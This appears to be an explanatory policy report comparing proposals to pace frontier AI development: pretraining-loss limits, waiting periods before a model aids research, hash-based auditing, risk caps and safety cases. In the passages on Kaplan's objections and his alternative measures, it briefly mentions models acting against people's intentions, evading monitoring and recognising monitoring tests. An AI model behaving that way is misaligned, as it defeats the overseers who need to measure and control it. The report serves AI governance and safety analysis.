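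overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of Pachocki's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the mathematical model. A small change in loss can evidently go with a very large change in what a model can do.

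Under the proposal, developers would commit to shared limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

This deals with one part of the dilemma. An ordinary threshold has to leave lead time, but if every developer stops at the limit until the safeguards work, the limit can be set close to the danger. A model's loss is also easier to measure than most abilities. Developers can track it during training, without writing month-long tasks or working to get the model to perform well on them. Earlier rules had a similar advantage. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that regulators could track the computing and energy used in pretraining and roughly predict the resulting models' abilities.

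Still, someone has to choose the limit, and a loss of 0.70 has no obvious connection with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Pachocki lists this lack of connection to practical tests among the proposal's difficulties. Even if 0.70 were the right limit, developers might have little time to prepare for it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

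The apparent acceleration could partly be measurement error. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code, and newer models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says this could explain the shape of the curve but doubts that it does.

One could also set the limit at today's frontier, without estimating where danger begins. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine a simple version in which developers train no models with a lower loss than today's best for at least the next few months. They think progress should slow down now in any case, so they aren't troubled by the weak link between loss and danger. People who don't already agree that progress should slow down now will think this limit comes too early.

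### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's loss curve, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss.

The most serious problem is that the loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and rewards steer it towards what works. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index.

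| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Epoch's own index has been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so if the scales are similar, the gap equals well over a year of progress. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

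Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that changing how the model trains would be enough and would cost almost nothing. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z gives every token containing it a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the loss is infinite, although the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this at once, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it splits text into tokens, or trained its model to predict several tokens at a time, because the company might have a good technical reason.

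A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also spend the time at the limit finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. If the limit were lifted or broken, or if someone stole the new methods, models could catch up very quickly.

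The history of OpenAI's models supports the first objection. Mowshowitz notes that their loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over most of that period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, their time horizon grew about 39-fold. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have stopped the unusually large GPT-4.5 but hardly anything else. Such a limit would matter much more now, because the loss has been falling quickly since GPT-5.3.

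In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit would leave untouched. The paper used a linear regression to predict the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on Epoch's index from their loss and release date. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent (95 percent interval: 35 to 75) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's choice of data.

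If that carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. The effect may be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else. But halving the pace would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to about seven. In the earlier example, if the company leaves no safety margin, that is the difference between being two months late and having ten months before the frontier reaches the latest workable line. Pachocki's limit may therefore do more good by slowing companies down than by marking the point where danger begins.

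Mowshowitz complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete alternative. Kaplan's reply lists three things to track alongside the loss: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer than the loss to the dangers people care about, but much harder to measure. A model may recognise a monitoring test, and even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could estimate the speed-up only roughly.

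Kaplan also warns that companies measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' curves fall but not their levels. This matters if all companies are to share one limit. Larsen and colleagues expect that a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of text, and Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. A bigger gap is that Pachocki's proposal does not say who would judge whether a company had kept to the limit.

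### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Amodei includes a speed limit among five principles for American legislation. A developer that finishes a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

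Anthropic has adopted 14 days for now. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen this period over time.

A wait gives testers time with a finished model before researchers start using it, and it lengthens the doubling time. It doesn't change the dangerous level or how long safeguards take. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so a 14-day wait is just about enough. OpenAI took less than four weeks to settle whether Astra was Critical, which a 60-day wait would cover comfortably. Anthropic took 87 days to finish safeguards it had already been working on for over a year, so a 90-day wait would barely have been enough to finish them. The laboratory trial with novices needed eight weeks for the practical work alone.

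The wait has a limited effect on the doubling time because research continues in the meantime. Suppose that a generation takes 90 days and that each new model makes research 20 percent faster than the previous one. Four such steps double the pace, which is roughly the acceleration METR found at Anthropic over a year. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 50 days with the new one. They lose ten days, so the generation takes 100 days instead of 90.

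The table applies this to the earlier example, which assumes a dangerous level of 333 hours, a year to build safeguards, tests every three months and no safety margin. Without a wait, the highest threshold that leaves enough time to build safeguards is 18.5 hours, and today's frontier is already at 27 hours.

| Wait | Doubling time if research stops | Latest workable line | Doubling time if research continues | Latest workable line |
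|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4.2 months | 27 hours | 3.7 months | 20 hours |
| 60 days | 6.0 months | 59 hours | 4.0 months | 25 hours |
| 90 days | 7.2 months | 79 hours | 4.2 months | 28 hours |

If research continues, only the 90-day wait puts the line ahead of the frontier, and the frontier would reach it about a week later.

Waiting periods had a similarly modest effect in a simulation. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added them to a model of accelerating AI research by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because the AI system already in use is only slightly behind the new one. The longer delay is about a third of a year, less than the extra year or two that Amodei had argued in an earlier essay could greatly reduce the risk.

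Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calculates that the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, assuming six more generations before people lose control and no progress while a company waits. He calls these assumptions optimistic and still finds the delay hopelessly short. He wants developers to stop altogether, whether or not their competitors do. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks a slowdown that long would require an agreement with China.

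A wait slows progress more when AI speeds up research more, an advantage that is easy to miss in these figures. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each new model makes research three times as fast and a generation would otherwise take 30 days, then during a 60-day wait the old model does only 20 days' worth of the new one's work, so the generation takes 70 days. A threshold based on the rate of progress would have this effect only after someone had measured the acceleration, whereas a wait applies from the start.

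The length of the wait also matters when models come out in quick succession. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic has three unreleased models dating from August, September and November. A 60-day wait would have kept the August model out of research until October, when its successor already existed. With a 14-day wait, researchers would have had each model long before the next was ready. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer delay, allowing only models trained at least nine months ago to help with AI research. At the current pace, those models would have less than a fifth of the frontier's time horizon, while a 14-day wait leaves a gap of about 9 percent.

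Waiting also restricts only one use of the model, so it does not stop a novice from asking for advice on weapons or a thief from copying the weights. Delaying the training of the next model does more to reduce those dangers, because the stronger model arrives later. A company can also use a few extra weeks well, at least when it has a backlog of security work. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks let it move staff to security work, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

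Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind Amodei's proposals, which he thinks requires Amodei to believe that good operations and moderate caution can make AI's risks acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. Anthropic wants to lead the industry so that other companies copy its safety practices, but he argues that its lead also makes those companies race harder towards superintelligence. He thinks even Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate". A two-week wait would change little about the race, though a wait required by law would at least apply to Anthropic's competitors too.

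### Checking that a developer waited

Outsiders cannot see which models a company's researchers have used. Under annawang's proposal, the developer files a hash with an auditor, which is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work out the weights from it. After filing, the developer may use that version of the model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. The period could start at 10 days and rise to 90.

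The hash proves that this exact model existed when the developer filed the hash, but not that nobody used the model in the meantime. To rule out such use, an auditor would need trustworthy records of what ran on the company's computers, or evaluators working inside the company.

Checking whether anyone used a model is also easier than checking why they used it. annawang would bar all internal use except safety testing, while Anthropic's 14-day commitment covers only research aimed at improving future models. If a researcher used the new model to repair a data pipeline, an auditor applying Anthropic's version would have to decide whether the repair was routine maintenance or work towards the next model.

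The auditor must also decide when two versions are different models. If every change restarts the wait, a company that finds a safety problem on day 50 of 60 has a good reason not to fix it. If small changes don't restart it, the company could file an early version and keep improving it during the wait. annawang proposes that an auditor could release a repaired model early, but only in an emergency and to deal with a specific incident. The developer could also keep training the model during the wait. Blocking training as well as release would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing and would build up an overhang.

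A waiting requirement also has to define which models it covers. A developer could release a series of models, each 20 percent better than the last, and claim that none was a significant advance. annawang proposes comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, so that the small steps add up. After four such steps, a model is about twice as capable as the one that waited. An auditor still has to measure that difference, and the error bar on a single time horizon can be several times as wide as the difference itself. A developer who wrongly claimed that a model was exempt would face a penalty, but only if someone could later show that the claim was wrong.

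Delaying every new model, however small the improvement, would remove that dispute without requiring anyone to measure capability. It would also delay harmless models by a few weeks.

### Limits on risk

A risk threshold caps the likelihood of a stated harm, regardless of a model's capabilities. Like Britain's limits for nuclear plants, the cap does not go out of date when the technology changes. It also takes safeguards into account, so a very capable model with strong safeguards could pass while a weaker model without any could fail.

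The difficulty is in estimating the risk. Take an invented cap of 0.01 percent a year on the chance that a model helps someone carry out an attack that kills more than a thousand people. An assessor might estimate that 20 people a year would try, that one in 100 of them would get past the safeguards, and that the model's help would make one in 1,000 of those succeed who would otherwise have failed. The yearly risk is then about

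20 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percent

That is twice the cap. But if each of the three numbers could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the true risk probably lies between 0.003 and 0.13 percent, a range that includes the cap.

An assessor who goes by the best estimate will ask the developer to halve the risk before release. One who wants to be fairly sure that the risk is under the cap will ask for a thirteenfold reduction, and one who wants to be fairly sure that the risk is over the cap before blocking release will allow it now. The choice among these three standards matters much more than whether the cap is 0.01 or 0.02 percent. Companies face the same choice in the zone of ambiguity.

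Fast progress makes this harder because each new generation of models changes the last number in the calculation, and perhaps the first two as well if more people try or attackers find better ways around the safeguards. The cap stays valid, but the estimate may hold for only two to four months.

### Safety cases

Requiring a safety case before each step puts the burden of proof on the developer, so nobody has to show that a model is dangerous. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

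On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, that documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making a case for AI as rigorous as one for an aircraft will be hard, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

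*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. The company documents how it trains models to behave well, isolates them and monitors them. Another member of the team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. A group of senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, reviews the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. A new problem that could invalidate the safety argument, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

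These rules apply during training, so they can catch the kind of danger that OpenAI's High level missed before the Hugging Face breach. They also don't depend on anyone having foreseen a particular ability, because a dissenter can raise something that no threshold covers.

But the reviewers need to know how strong an argument has to be. If they require proof that the model is safe, they will stop nearly every run once models are in the zone of ambiguity, and the safety case will have the same effect as a threshold set too early. Approving any run that nobody can show to be dangerous would have the same effect as setting the threshold too late. OpenAI's guidelines describe who decides and what they must look at, but don't make clear how much residual risk would be too much.

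The vetoes make it harder for a bad argument to get through, though perhaps not by much. Suppose each of three reviewers would wrongly approve a dangerous run 20 percent of the time. If they judged independently, all three would approve it less than 1 percent of the time. But they work for the same company, read the same documents and want the same model to succeed, so they will often make the same mistake, and the true figure could be close to 20 percent. The vetoes would also block some safe runs. If each reviewer independently vetoed one safe run in ten, together they would block 27 percent of them.

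Outside reviewers would have less reason to share the company's mistakes. OpenAI intends to give auditors enough access to check whether a safety case holds up, and to share the documents with internal oversight bodies such as its safety and security committee, but its own executives still hold the vetoes. Larsen and colleagues think a company could game a promise to "write a viable safety case" more easily than a limit on loss, even with no value given for Z, because the limit at least involves a concrete number.
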